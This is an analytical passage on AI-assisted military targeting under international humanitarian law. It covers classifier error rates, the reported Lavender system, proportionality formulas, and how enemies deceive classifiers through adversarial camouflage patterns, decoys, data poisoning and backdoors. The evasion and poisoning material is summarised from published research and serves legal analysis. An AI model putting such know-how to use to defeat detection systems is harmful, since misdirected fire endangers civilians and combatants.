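The program is the same in every row. With 100 military objectives, a marked building is more likely to be civilian than military, but with 1,000, about five in six marked buildings are military. To know which row applies, an officer has to estimate from other intelligence how many military objectives the city contains. The number of buildings the program marks is a poor guide, since it marks 209 when there are 10 military objectives and 288 when there are 100.

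Solving the problem by improving the software would be difficult. To bring the share of wrong marks in the middle row down to 10% without losing recall, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%. Narrowing the search may be easier. If an intercepted message places a headquarters in a particular block, the program can examine 50 buildings instead of 10,000 and will wrongly mark about one.

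A second source also helps if it makes different mistakes. Voss recommends collecting a different kind of intelligence, such as radio emissions to check an image. Suppose radio monitoring confirms 90% of the real military objectives among the 288 marked buildings and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. About 81 military objectives and 10 civilian buildings remain, so the share of wrong marks falls from 69% to 11%. If the second source is a database whose labels came from the same old images, it will probably confirm the same mistakes and add little evidence.

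### Combining weak signs

When fighters wear no uniform, there may be no single sign that is reliable enough to identify them. Wolf describes how a system can combine several weak signs into a "composite proxy feature". In his hypothetical example, someone who shows all ten signs on a list has a 90% probability of belonging to the armed group. With nine signs the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70%. Other signs count against membership. If a group has almost no female fighters, learning that a person is a woman could reduce the probability from 90% to 0.1%.

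How much a combination of signs adds depends on whether the signs are independent. Suppose that 2% of a city's adults belong to an armed group, and that three signs are each three times as common among members as among other people. If the signs are independent within each group, someone who shows all three has about a 36% chance of being a member. Now suppose that two of the signs are changing phones often and moving house often, and that both result from displacement by fighting. The two then count as one sign, and the chance falls to about 16%. A program can learn that two signs overlap if the overlap appears in its training data, but not if the displacement began after the data were collected.

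The army also has to decide how many of the signs a person must show. In another of Wolf's examples, a person who shows all the signs has a 99% probability of being a member, but only half of the members show them all. If the army requires all the signs, it wrongly marks very few people but misses half of the members. Requiring fewer signs finds more members but also marks more civilians.

Wolf's definition of the "rate of false positives" resembles the false positive rate, the share of all civilians whom the system wrongly marks. But his worked figures for it count mistakes among the people marked, which makes them false discovery rates. The difference matters a great deal in a large population. A false positive rate of 1% among a million civilians would put 10,000 of them on the list, however few fighters there were.

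Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of relaxing the requirement. If the group has 1,000 members, the full set of signs marks about 505 people, five of them civilians. Suppose a looser requirement adds 300 members and 100 civilians. About 12% of the 905 people now on the list are civilians, but among the 400 just added, the figure is 25%. Article 50(1) asks about doubt over "a person", so an officer considering one of those 400 should use the 25% figure, because the average for the whole list makes the evidence against that person look stronger than it is.

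### How much checking is feasible?

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to verify a target. A 1980 weapons convention defines the word as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several states, including Britain and France, have adopted that definition for Additional Protocol I. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* notes that the Pentagon's 2023 revision added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets.

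Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that an attacker must take a precaution if its humanitarian benefit, mainly the civilians it would save, outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. The first precaution is therefore to find out how often the system is wrong, since nobody can estimate the benefit of a further check without knowing that. If two in ten marks are wrong, a better combination of signs that halves the errors would spare 100 civilians for every 1,000 people marked. If one in 100 is wrong, the same improvement would spare only five, which might not justify a long delay.

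The same reasoning applies to the buildings in the table. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to check each marked building and is always right. With 100 military objectives in the city, the analyst finds a mistake about every hour and a half. With 1,000, finding one takes six hours. Checking is most worthwhile where targets are rare. But an officer who has heard only about the program's 90% recall might see the least need for checking there.

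Schmitt and Schauss also weigh military disadvantage against the risk to civilians, but they excuse an attacker from a precaution only if the disadvantage is excessive compared with the risk. When the two are about equal, their test requires the precaution, but Wolf's wording does not. Both readings leave the attacker considerable discretion, because the attacker estimates both the disadvantage and the risk. Wolf does recognise that, regardless of military disadvantage, using a system may amount to an indiscriminate attack if its marks are wrong extremely often and the people reviewing them do not correct the errors.

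Attackers can also influence what is feasible by how they organise a campaign. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that uses AI to speed up decisions cannot then cite lack of time as a reason for skipping checks. The argument is sound where the army could have chosen a slower pace, but less so where an enemy missile launcher will move in ten minutes. Similar reasoning could apply to resources. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that a Pentagon programme begun in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. A commander may be unable to produce such a map on the day, but the government chose to end the programme that would have supplied it.

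### The reported Lavender system

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to rate Gaza's residents. Anonymous intelligence sources told the magazine that the software learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives and looked for them in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100, and anyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target. The characteristics reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

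The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Wolf describes Israel's argument that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which the army verifies targets as it would without such software, and notes that the factual basis of the magazine's report is disputed. Human Rights Watch, however, lists Lavender among systems that classify people or objects, and says that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records of how it set the threshold and how many proposed targets its analysts rejected.

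If the magazine's account is right, the rating looks like a percentage. Wolf treats it as the probability that a resident was an operative, but a rating of 80 would mean an 80% probability only if the army had calibrated the ratings. No published test shows that it did.

The magazine reported one accuracy check. Its sources said intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked, and found it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved the system for wide use. Taken at face value, the result means a false discovery rate of about 10%, or about 1,000 errors for every 10,000 people marked.

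A random sample of several hundred can estimate that figure to within a few percentage points. The more serious uncertainty is what the reviewers counted as correct. If they consulted the same records as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians, so affiliation alone did not make someone a lawful target. The result would also apply only to the threshold and conditions at the time of the check. A lower threshold would have added people with weaker evidence against them. As the war displaced most of Gaza's population, frequent changes of address became ordinary for civilians, so the same rating would have become weaker evidence.

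After the software proposed a target, an officer reportedly checked only whether the person was male. The sources said there were no known female operatives, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Wolf classes this as a real precaution because it uses a fact the software had not already applied. The check can remove women from the list, but it provides no evidence about whether a man is a fighter or a civilian.

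The army could still have used the number of women removed in this way to estimate how many civilian men remained on the list. If the signs were equally common among civilian men and civilian women, the software would have marked roughly equal numbers of each, so each woman removed would suggest that about one civilian man was still on the list. If civilian men were more likely than women to share a WhatsApp group with a militant, there would be more than one civilian man for each woman removed.

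## What if the enemy sets out to deceive the classifier?

The error rates in the last two sections describe how often a classifier is wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it, but an enemy in war has every reason to try. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, let Marines try to sneak up on a robot that detected people. According to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023), the algorithm had six days of training, and then eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it. It detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres and two hid under a cardboard box. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* adds that another walked up dressed as a fir tree, and that the algorithm had been trained to detect people walking.

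The detector's misses were not random, because the Marines deliberately chose shapes and movements that its training had not covered. If it had missed one person in ten at random, all eight Marines would have got past it about once in 100 million attempts. The test is at least three years old, and a current detector would probably do better. Engineers could also add somersaults to the training data, but the Marines would then look for another way to evade the detector.

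An enemy has a strong motive to look for ways to fool the classifier, because a label can determine what gets attacked. The software usually relies on proxy features, and an enemy can alter many of them without changing the legal facts. An army can repaint a truck or change its soldiers' clothes in an afternoon, but it can't as easily change the truck's weight or avoid bringing shells to its guns.

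### Hiding a military object

Armies have long used branches, nets and paint to hide equipment. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of military vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage, which is meant to hide them from several kinds of sensor. Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles remain visible and the difficulty is telling similar models apart. Mistaking one model for another matters little legally if every candidate is a tank or a howitzer, but much more if some are civilian excavators.

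Researchers have also developed camouflage to deceive software. An adversarial pattern is an image that an algorithm has adjusted, step by step, until it lowers a detector's score. A person may see a colourful print on what is obviously a car.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report outdoor results for printed patterns on or around three real cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. The patterns cut the detector's average confidence that a vehicle was present to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. A detector can still report a car at reduced confidence, so these figures are not miss rates. The attacker knew everything about the detector, an old model, YOLOv3. The paper credits its table of outdoor results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new.

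Part of the effect comes from covering the car with any pattern at all. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the detector's average precision was 56% on unaltered images. A random pattern on the roof reduced it to 20%, and an optimised pattern reduced it to 6%. The random pattern therefore achieved about 70% of the optimised pattern's reduction in average precision. On the researchers' confidence measure, however, the optimised pattern's effect was two and a half times as large as the random pattern's.

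In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared decals optimised to fool vision models with control decals of the same size. They allowed only colours that a particular printer could reproduce and tested the decals in simulated aerial images. Against four object detectors, the optimised decals succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than the controls. Against segmentation models, which label individual pixels instead of drawing boxes, the advantage ranged from almost nothing to about 60 points.

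Against one segmentation model, the success rate in near-vertical views fell from 69% at heights of 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres, as the camera lost the fine detail of the pattern. When the researchers designed a separate decal for each of 24 images, every attack succeeded, but a single decal intended for any vehicle succeeded in 42% of the same images. The lower figure is more realistic because an enemy rarely knows in advance exactly what picture a drone will take.

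Shrestha and colleagues also photographed a printed decal on two die-cast model cars. None of the 21 tests at suitable simulated heights succeeded. If the true success rate were p, the probability of 21 failures in a row would be

(1 − p)^21,

which is 5% when p is about 13%. The experiment is therefore evidence against success rates above 13%, but not against the 12% that the simulation predicted. The researchers warn against applying the limit to full-size vehicles outdoors. The same caution applies to *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), whose "real-world" tests used model cars at 1:24 scale.

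Patterns on clothing may work better. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that its pattern hid people from eight detectors with success rates of 40% to 96%, while an older pattern stayed below 10% against six of the eight. The researchers printed their pattern on a shirt and trousers, filmed the wearer from a drone and report that it still worked. An army that tested its detector only against the older pattern could have wrongly concluded that patterned clothing was no threat.

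### Making something else look military

The best-documented deceptions in current wars are decoys. Modern War Institute's *False targets, real survivability*, by two American air defence officers, describes how Ukrainian units protect their Patriot air defence systems with copies made of painted wood, metal and broken parts. Soldiers move the copies around and tend to them after strikes to make the site's routine believable. The copies don't need to be perfect, because jamming and air defences force Russia to rely on cheap drones with low-resolution video.

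Russian officials claimed to have destroyed as many as ten Patriot systems in 2025, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October of that year and was still using Patriots. The officers attribute the mismatch to the decoys, but exaggeration by Russian officials would also explain it, so the figures alone can't show how many copies Russia hit. An anonymous Ukrainian official quoted in *Washington Post* (The Kyiv Independent, 2022) said that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks.

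Russia uses decoys on a larger scale. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counts 3,065 of the 5,131 Shahed-type drones Russia launched in December 2025 as strike drones and the other 40% as decoys.

None of these accounts separates the software's errors from its users' errors. But a copy good enough to fool a human analyst has many of the features that a classifier would use. Suppose a program detects 90% of the 20 real launchers in a region and also marks 80% of 40 copies as launchers. It reports 50 launchers, of which 32, or 64%, are fakes, although its score on the original test images hasn't changed. Decoys can also help the side that deploys them after its opponent has recognised them. A manufacturer interviewed in Forces News' *Bouncy castles battlefield Ukraine deploying inflatable AFVs* says they cause doubt, especially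 if someone moves them.

An attacker who fires at a wooden decoy launcher in an empty field wastes a missile. If the decoy is beside a block of flats, the strike could also kill the residents, even if the attacker never intended to hit the flats.

An adversary could also alter an ordinary civilian object. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes a 2017 experiment in which MIT researchers printed a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% confidence, even when they turned it around. Kwik imagines a similar pattern that makes a weapon misidentify handbags as rifles near a busy market. The experiment shows that a solid object, not just an edited photograph, can cause this kind of error, but a test of one object on one classifier is weak evidence of how often the deception would work in a war.

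### Making a military object look civilian

Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked ships with uncrewed boats. Some were converted fishing boats, and some carried dummies to make them look crewed. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested whether a printed pattern on the hull could fool the detector on a shore camera. In digital tests, the patterns hid the boat in 5% to 29% of attempts, depending on the detector and what the attacker knew about it. None of 420 attempts made the detector label the boat as a civilian type. A hidden boat is also easier to counter than a mislabelled one, because radar would still track it, and the mismatch between radar and camera could raise an alarm.

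The failure to change the label may be specific to this setting. Reifschneider cites an earlier experiment in which a similar technique changed the label from "car" to "bus" in more than 90% of digital and physical trials. An attacker using a converted fishing boat doesn't need a pattern, because the boat already looks like a fishing boat.

Reifschneider therefore assumes that the disguise fools the camera and asks whether the boat's movement would expose it. The study replaced the final stretches of civilian vessels' recorded tracks with simulated attacks. For supposed pleasure boats heading straight for the protected site at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast they were approaching it flagged 94% to 95%, while a check on speed alone flagged about 12%. The tracks came from ships' own position broadcasts, not radar, so a real system might perform differently.

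An attacker who knows about both checks can move more slowly, but that gives the defenders more time to respond. Together, the checks wrongly flagged 4.9% of all civilian approaches and 12.3% of those by pleasure boats. If attack boats are rare, most flags will be on civilians in a hurry. It is therefore acceptable to send a patrol boat to look at a flagged boat, but not to fire on it because of the flag alone.

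### Which deceptions are lawful?

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary's confidence that the law protects someone or something, intending to betray that confidence. The article gives feigning civilian status as an example. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and other recognised emblems, even if no one is hurt.

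A net over a tank, a wooden copy of a Patriot missile system and a pattern that merely hides a boat are ruses. A fighter who dresses as a civilian to get close to a patrol and shoot at it commits perfidy. If an attack boat disguised as a civilian fishing boat kills sailors, the people who sent it have probably committed perfidy too.

The case is less clear if a fighter uses a civilian disguise only to escape. Kwik uses the term "simple perfidy" for abusing legal protection to gain a military benefit without killing, injuring or capturing anyone. Article 37 does not prohibit such conduct, although the conduct still makes attackers less willing to trust civilian appearance.

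### Can anyone commit perfidy against a machine?

Suppose soldiers wear a pattern that makes an autonomous weapon label them "civilian", then walk past it and kill the troops it was guarding. They have exploited civilians' legal protection, but it is unclear whose confidence they betrayed.

Kwik considers two interpretations of Article 37. One treats the weapon as an extension of its user's will, so deceiving the weapon deceives the user. Kwik prefers the other, under which the "adversary" must be a human, because a machine only executes its programming and cannot be fooled. If a false label leads a human operator to cancel a strike, the argument that this is perfidy is stronger, because a person has believed something untrue about legal protection.

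The wording supports Kwik, as "confidence" and "believe" normally describe people, though the result is awkward. A fighter in civilian clothes would commit perfidy by killing someone after a sentry held fire, but not after an automated gun did. The harm would be the same in both cases, and armies would have the same reason to stop sparing people who look like civilians.

One way to avoid this result is to look at the commander who set the gun to spare civilians. That commander relied on civilian appearance, but did so in advance, without looking at a particular person. This approach works well for an ordinary disguise, but less well for a pattern that looks like random colours to everyone, because the wearer isn't pretending to be a civilian in any sense a commander would recognise. Wearing such a pattern exploits a flaw in the software, which seems closer to jamming a radar.

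The soldiers' intention also matters. Soldiers who want to avoid the label "soldier" may not know whether the software will classify them as civilians, medics or trees. Kwik thinks an intention to abuse legal protection would be easier to establish if the soldiers deliberately chose a protected label.

The rule on emblems doesn't depend on this debate. Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck is improper use whether a pilot sees it or a camera records it. A pattern that a classifier labels "red cross" but that doesn't look like one is harder to fit into Article 38, because a truck painted with it would not be displaying the emblem.

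Kwik also discusses a pattern that makes a weapon detect dozens of non-existent civilians on a roof and cancel an attack as disproportionate. Using real civilians to protect a military objective is unlawful human shielding. Kwik's first instinct is that faking civilians is different because it puts nobody in danger, but Kwik accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue the opposite.

### When deception redirects fire

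If a ruse makes a bomb miss, the side that dropped the bomb is still the attacker. Kwik argues that whether the side that deceives an AI system should also take on an attacker's duties depends mainly on what that side intended or could reasonably foresee.

| What the deceiver wants | Does Kwik class the deception as an attack? |
|---|---|
| The system fires on its own side | Yes |
| The system fires on civilians | Yes, and directing violence at civilians is unlawful |
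| The system wastes its fire, no matter on what | Yes, if the deceiver can reasonably foresee the resulting harm |
| The system becomes less accurate in general | Yes, if the deceiver can reasonably foresee the resulting harm |
| The system misses real targets | Normally no, though a broader reading could include serious interference with military operations |

An army whose deception counts as an attack must observe distinction, proportionality and the precautions in Article 57. For example, if it tricks an enemy drone into firing on the enemy's own tanks, it has to consider the civilians near those tanks. It could wait until fewer civilians are nearby.

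If the deception isn't an attack, the deceiving party has fewer duties. It must still distinguish between civilian and military objects under Article 48, take constant care to spare civilians under Article 57(1), and take the precautions required of defenders under Article 58. It doesn't have to weigh incidental harm against military advantage. But Kwik notes that it may not use a deception that will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street.

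An adversary may poison a classifier by inserting misleading examples into its training data, perhaps months before anyone uses it. The adversary may then have no idea where the errors will occur, so Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely to count as an attack. A backdoor is a hidden response that an adversary trains into the system and later triggers with a chosen signal. Because the adversary controls when the response occurs and often what results, a backdoor is the most likely to count as an attack.

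Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 expert restatement of the law. The manual shifts responsibility to hackers who direct a weapon at targets of their choice or intend it to strike indiscriminately. If indiscriminate fire is only foreseeable, the manual suggests that the weapon's user keeps the attacker's duties, although the hacker may breach Articles 57(1) and 58(c). Kwik would treat the hacker as an attacker in that case too. Some adversarial patterns are invisible to people, so the user may be unable to protect civilians from their effects, but the person who made the pattern knows about it.

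That is a good reason to give the deceiver more duties, but the word "attack" may not always fit, because the Protocol defines it as violence "against the adversary". Kwik gives a historical example of diverting fire without caring what it hits instead. In the Second World War, the British fed Germany false intelligence that caused German bombers to hit civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. If the British could foresee the deaths, Kwik's framework seems to consider them to have attacked their own towns. Article 58 is a more natural fit, because it covers a defender's duty to protect civilians under its control. But it requires only feasible precautions and has no proportionality test, so it would protect those civilians less than Kwik's approach.

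### What the user of the system must foresee

Under Article 51(8), the enemy's breach does not release the system's user from its own obligations. The user must secure the training data, test the system against likely deceptions, monitor it in operation and intervene when something goes wrong. An enemy can exploit outside help with training. Kwik mentions that the Pentagon relied on online gig workers to label images for drone software. An enemy who infiltrated such a workforce could mislabel images.

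Kwik limits the user's responsibility to deceptions that the user can foresee and identify. This limit is fair if an enemy has hidden a sophisticated backdoor despite careful security checks. It shouldn't excuse a commander who knows that the enemy uses decoys but has never heard of the particular decoy that fooled the system. Research on adversarial patterns and reports of the wooden launchers in Ukraine are public. A commander who sends a weapon with a single camera into a crowded market can foresee that someone may deceive it, and can add another sensor, require a human check or use the weapon elsewhere.

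### Emblems and lists of protected sites

Hospitals, unlike an enemy trying to deceive the classifier, usually want attackers to recognise them. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, most of them caused by human error. In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition hit hospitals that had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent. An emblem is easy to miss at night or through dust, and its colours may not show up on an infrared sensor.

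Devitt and colleagues describe a standard object detector that finds red crosses on hospital tents and trucks. Such a program could alert a pilot who had overlooked the emblem. If it found no emblem, that would prove little, since the law protects a hospital even if its emblem is missing or covered in dust.

Fighters could abuse the system by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. If the software automatically blocked every attack on a marked vehicle, the false emblem would protect the truck. If it instead stopped the attack until a person had checked, the emblem would gain the fighters time but not lasting protection. Real ambulances would keep most of the benefit, provided that the person had time to check and better evidence than the emblem itself.

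*A next generation protective emblem* proposes a sign that autonomous weapons could detect on several frequencies, and considers encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. Even if these measures made the sign harder to copy, they couldn't show whether anyone had moved rockets into a hospital after it received the sign.

The ICRC's digital emblem would mark the computers and networks of hospitals and humanitarian organisations so that people conducting cyber operations know to spare them, as the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains. It would not help a drone recognise a hospital's roof. After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem. The project's second phase began in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). Technical standards are still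 being prepared, and the ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* lists a related report for January 2028.

A shared feed of protected locations could help more directly. Devitt and colleagues propose a network based on Whiteflag, a protocol that lets armies and humanitarian organisations exchange messages about protected people and places. The network would record these messages on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly alter. If a clinic moved into a tent across town, its staff could report the new position without waiting for an army to revise its no-strike list.

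A permanent record would make it easier to find out who had registered a weapons depot as a clinic, but it wouldn't prevent the false entry. Comparing the feed with recent images could expose some false entries. An attacker who ignored the whole feed because a few entries were false would endanger the real clinics.

Accurate entries also carry a risk, because an army that wants to destroy hospitals could use the feed to find them. Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times investigations into deliberate Russian and Syrian attacks on medical facilities. They accept that better information reduces harm only if its recipients intend to obey the law. A clinic therefore has to judge whether the armies around it intend to do so before it shares its location, and it may have to share it with all of them.

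## Can the proportionality rule be computed?

An army that knows where a clinic is can avoid aiming at it, but could still kill patients by bombing an ammunition depot across the road. Whether it may legally bomb the depot depends on the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

Applying the rule takes three steps, which Zając (2023) separates in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*: estimating the incidental harm, valuing the military advantage and judging whether the harm is excessive. Zając, a philosopher, writes about ethics rather than law but starts from the legal wording, and argues that different people can carry out the steps. An engineer who doesn't know why the army wants to destroy a depot could estimate how many patients a particular bomb would kill, and a general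 could judge how much losing the shells would slow the enemy without knowing how blast waves travel. Someone would still have to decide how many patients' deaths destroying the depot could justify.

### Estimating the harm

Armed forces already use software for the first step, which they call collateral damage estimation. Staff specify a weapon, target, place and time, and the software predicts what the explosion would damage. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) mentions blast-radius calculations, casualty models and tables that give the probability of civilian harm. Zając calls this work "physics, not ethics" and notes that even sceptics of autonomous weapons accept that machines can do it in its basic form.

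A simple version takes the number of civilians in each building, multiplies it by the probability that each of them would die, and adds up the results:

expected deaths = Σ (civilians in the building × probability of death).

If 40 people are in the clinic and each has a 10% chance of dying, the estimate is four deaths. If another 160 people have taken shelter in its corridors, the right figure is 20, even though the blast model hasn't changed. Mistakes about distinction also distort the estimate. If planners mistake a school for part of a naval base, the school becomes a target and they have no reason to include its pupils in the expected harm.

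Indirect deaths, such as those that follow a blackout, are harder to predict. Zając would count them, and suggests storing the locations of essential infrastructure in an autonomous weapon's memory and restricting attacks nearby. This is practical because those locations rarely change. But estimating the deaths also requires knowing how long the power would stay off and which hospitals have generators.

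### Casualty cut-offs

Some armed forces compare the harm estimate with a fixed number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Dorsey explains that if the expected civilian deaths fall below this number, an officer may be able to approve the strike without asking a superior. The United States and allies in the coalition against Islamic State have used such values. Dorsey also cites an anonymous source who told *+972 Magazine* that Israeli forces could, without special permission, kill 20 civilians in a strike on anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform.

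A cut-off is a policy about who must approve a strike, and the law contains no such number. Suppose the cut-off is ten expected civilian deaths. A strike expected to kill eight civilians to destroy one empty army truck would fall below it, but would almost certainly be excessive. A strike expected to kill twelve civilians to stop a missile attack on a city would need a senior officer's approval, but could well be lawful. A low cut-off can protect civilians by sending more strikes to senior officers and their lawyers, but it becomes dangerous if officers treat every number below it as acceptable.

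Ratios for a whole war can mislead in a similar way. According to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025), an Israeli military spokesman said in December 2023 that a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter was "tremendously positive". The article takes this as a claim that the killing was proportionate, though it allows that he may have been thinking of the separate rules on self-defence. Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* argues that the legal test applies to particular attacks, not to totals. In one imaginary campaign, ten strikes each kill one fighter and two civilians. In another, nine strikes each kill one fighter and no civilians, and the tenth kills a junior fighter and 20 civilians. Both campaigns have a ratio of two to one, but the tenth strike in the second is much harder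 to defend than any strike in the first.

### A formula for the rule

The most explicit attempt to write these duties as mathematics comes from Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a position paper from 2022. They design a hypothetical targeting system around the steps that NATO commanders follow when they plan an attack. If H is the incidental harm and A the military advantage, its three main rules are:

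1. If two targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one with the lower H.
2. An attack is lawful if H / A ≤ p, where p is the limit beyond which harm is excessive.
3. Among the available options, prefer the one with the lowest H / A.

The first rule comes from Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, the second from the proportionality rule and the third from the duty to minimise incidental harm. The table applies them to two invented attacks, with harm measured in expected deaths and advantage in points on some scale.

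| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (H) | 2 | 10 |
| Advantage (A) | 10 | 100 |
| H / A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lawful if p = 0.25? | Yes | Yes |
| Lawful if p = 0.15? | No | Yes |
| Lawful if p = 0.05? | No | No |

Rule 1 shouldn't apply here, because one advantage is ten times the other. But when its conditions fail, the printed formula selects the other target, so a program that followed it literally would choose a target based on the order in which it compared them.

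When p is 0.15, rule 2 forbids the attack that kills two people and allows the one that kills ten. This matches the law, under which even small losses can be excessive if the target has little military value.

Rule 3 is more troubling because, if both attacks are lawful, it selects Attack 2, which would cause eight more deaths. Article 57 requires attackers to minimise incidental harm, not harm per unit of advantage. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) listed minimising harm and refraining from disproportionate attacks as separate duties.

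One argument for the ratio is that if the army needed 100 points of advantage and could get them only through ten attacks like Attack 1, it would kill 20 people instead of ten. Kwik and colleagues also point out that commanders need not take a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, and a ratio is one way to include that loss. But the rule doesn't account for whether the army needs the extra advantage. If the army only needs to close a bridge for two days, and Attack 1 would do that, the greater advantage of destroying the bridge permanently is a poor reason to kill eight more people.

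Rule 3 works well when all the options achieve the same military result. If either of two bombs would destroy the depot, the one with the lower ratio kills fewer people. A better general rule would therefore be to fix the required military result first, find the least harmful feasible way to achieve it, and only then assess whether the remaining harm is excessive. This order would fit the argument in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during any proportionality assessment.

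### The 2023 version

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) replaced harm in the formulas with a score for civilian well-being, C, which they describe as inversely proportional to harm. Rule 3 now selects the option with the highest A × C. If C = 1 / H, this is equivalent to the old rule and still selects Attack 2.

The new version of rule 2 seems to contain a mistake. It says that an attack passes the proportionality test if

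A ≤ p × C.

With harm held constant, a greater military advantage makes this condition harder to meet, which reverses the legal rule. The surrounding text still describes attacks as unlawful when the harm is too high for the advantage. Substituting C = 1 / H into the 2022 rule would give A × C ≥ 1 / p instead.

Rule 1 also no longer depends on the order of the targets, but it now compares only options with exactly equal advantages, whereas Article 57(3) covers options with "similar" advantages. A program that scored two targets' advantages at 50 and 50.1 would never compare the harm to civilians, and exact ties would be rare.

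The model also requires an option to pass every test, including a minimum advantage set by the commander. Suppose the commander needs an advantage of at least 50, and a third attack has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 20. Only the third attack passes rule 3, because it has the lowest ratio, but its advantage is below the minimum. Attack 2 meets the minimum but fails rule 3. The system would report that no attack is acceptable, even if Attack 2 were the least harmful way to do what the commander needs.

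The model averages the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the harm score is the number of deaths, an attack with a 10% chance of killing 50 people scores the same as one that is certain to kill five. The model also leaves out results without a "reasonable chance" of occurring, and someone has to decide what minimum probability counts as reasonable. If the minimum were 15%, the expected harm of the first attack would drop from five deaths to zero.

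### Who sets p, and what is a unit of advantage?

Programmers could correct most of these faults fairly easily. Choosing p is a different kind of problem, because neither the treaty nor the two papers give it a value. In the table, lowering p from 0.25 to 0.15 makes Attack 1 unlawful, and lowering it to 0.05 makes both attacks unlawful. A government could set one value for all its forces, or each commander could choose one. Either choice would set an exchange rate between civilian deaths and military gains, which states left open when they wrote "excessive" in the treaty.

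The value of p is also meaningless without a unit of advantage. Harm at least has a natural unit if one counts only deaths. Zając cites the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which limits military advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. But the value of destroying a tank, like that of destroying a bridge, depends on the attacker's plans.

Officers might agree that Attack 2 offers a greater advantage than Attack 1 without agreeing that it is exactly ten times as great. If they scored its advantage at 40 points instead of 100, its ratio would be 10 / 40 = 0.25, and rule 3 would switch to Attack 1, even though the officers would still rank the two targets in the same order. Dividing by advantage requires a measure of how many times greater one advantage is than another, which a ranking can't provide.

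*Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity* (van den Boogaard, 2019) treats the chance of success as a third component of the rule. If Attack 2 has a 50% chance of success but will kill ten people whether or not it succeeds, its expected advantage falls to 50 points and its ratio doubles to 0.2.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates an officer and an AI system assessing proportionality together. Their "military advantage" score depends partly on how much authority the model assigns them, not only on the target. Under high uncertainty, the score falls below zero while the expected harm stays high. In the 2022 formula, a harm of 5 and an advantage of −10 would give a ratio of −0.5. That is below any positive p, so without an extra check the program would approve an attack that helped the enemy.

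Kwik and colleagues describe the aim of their first paper as "explorative". They wanted to show that a programmer could lay out the legal tests, and they don't claim that anyone could build the parts. Zurek and colleagues say that the hardest and most controversial part is scoring the harm and the advantage, not comparing the scores. They also hold that the commander stays responsible whatever the machine does. These caveats are a fair defence of the papers as research. The formulas show which numbers someone would have to supply, and parts of the system could be useful separately, such as a module that compares the harm from different bombs. But the papers don't show that the rule as a whole can be computed, because they take the scores for harm and advantage as given.

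### Do experts give the same answers?

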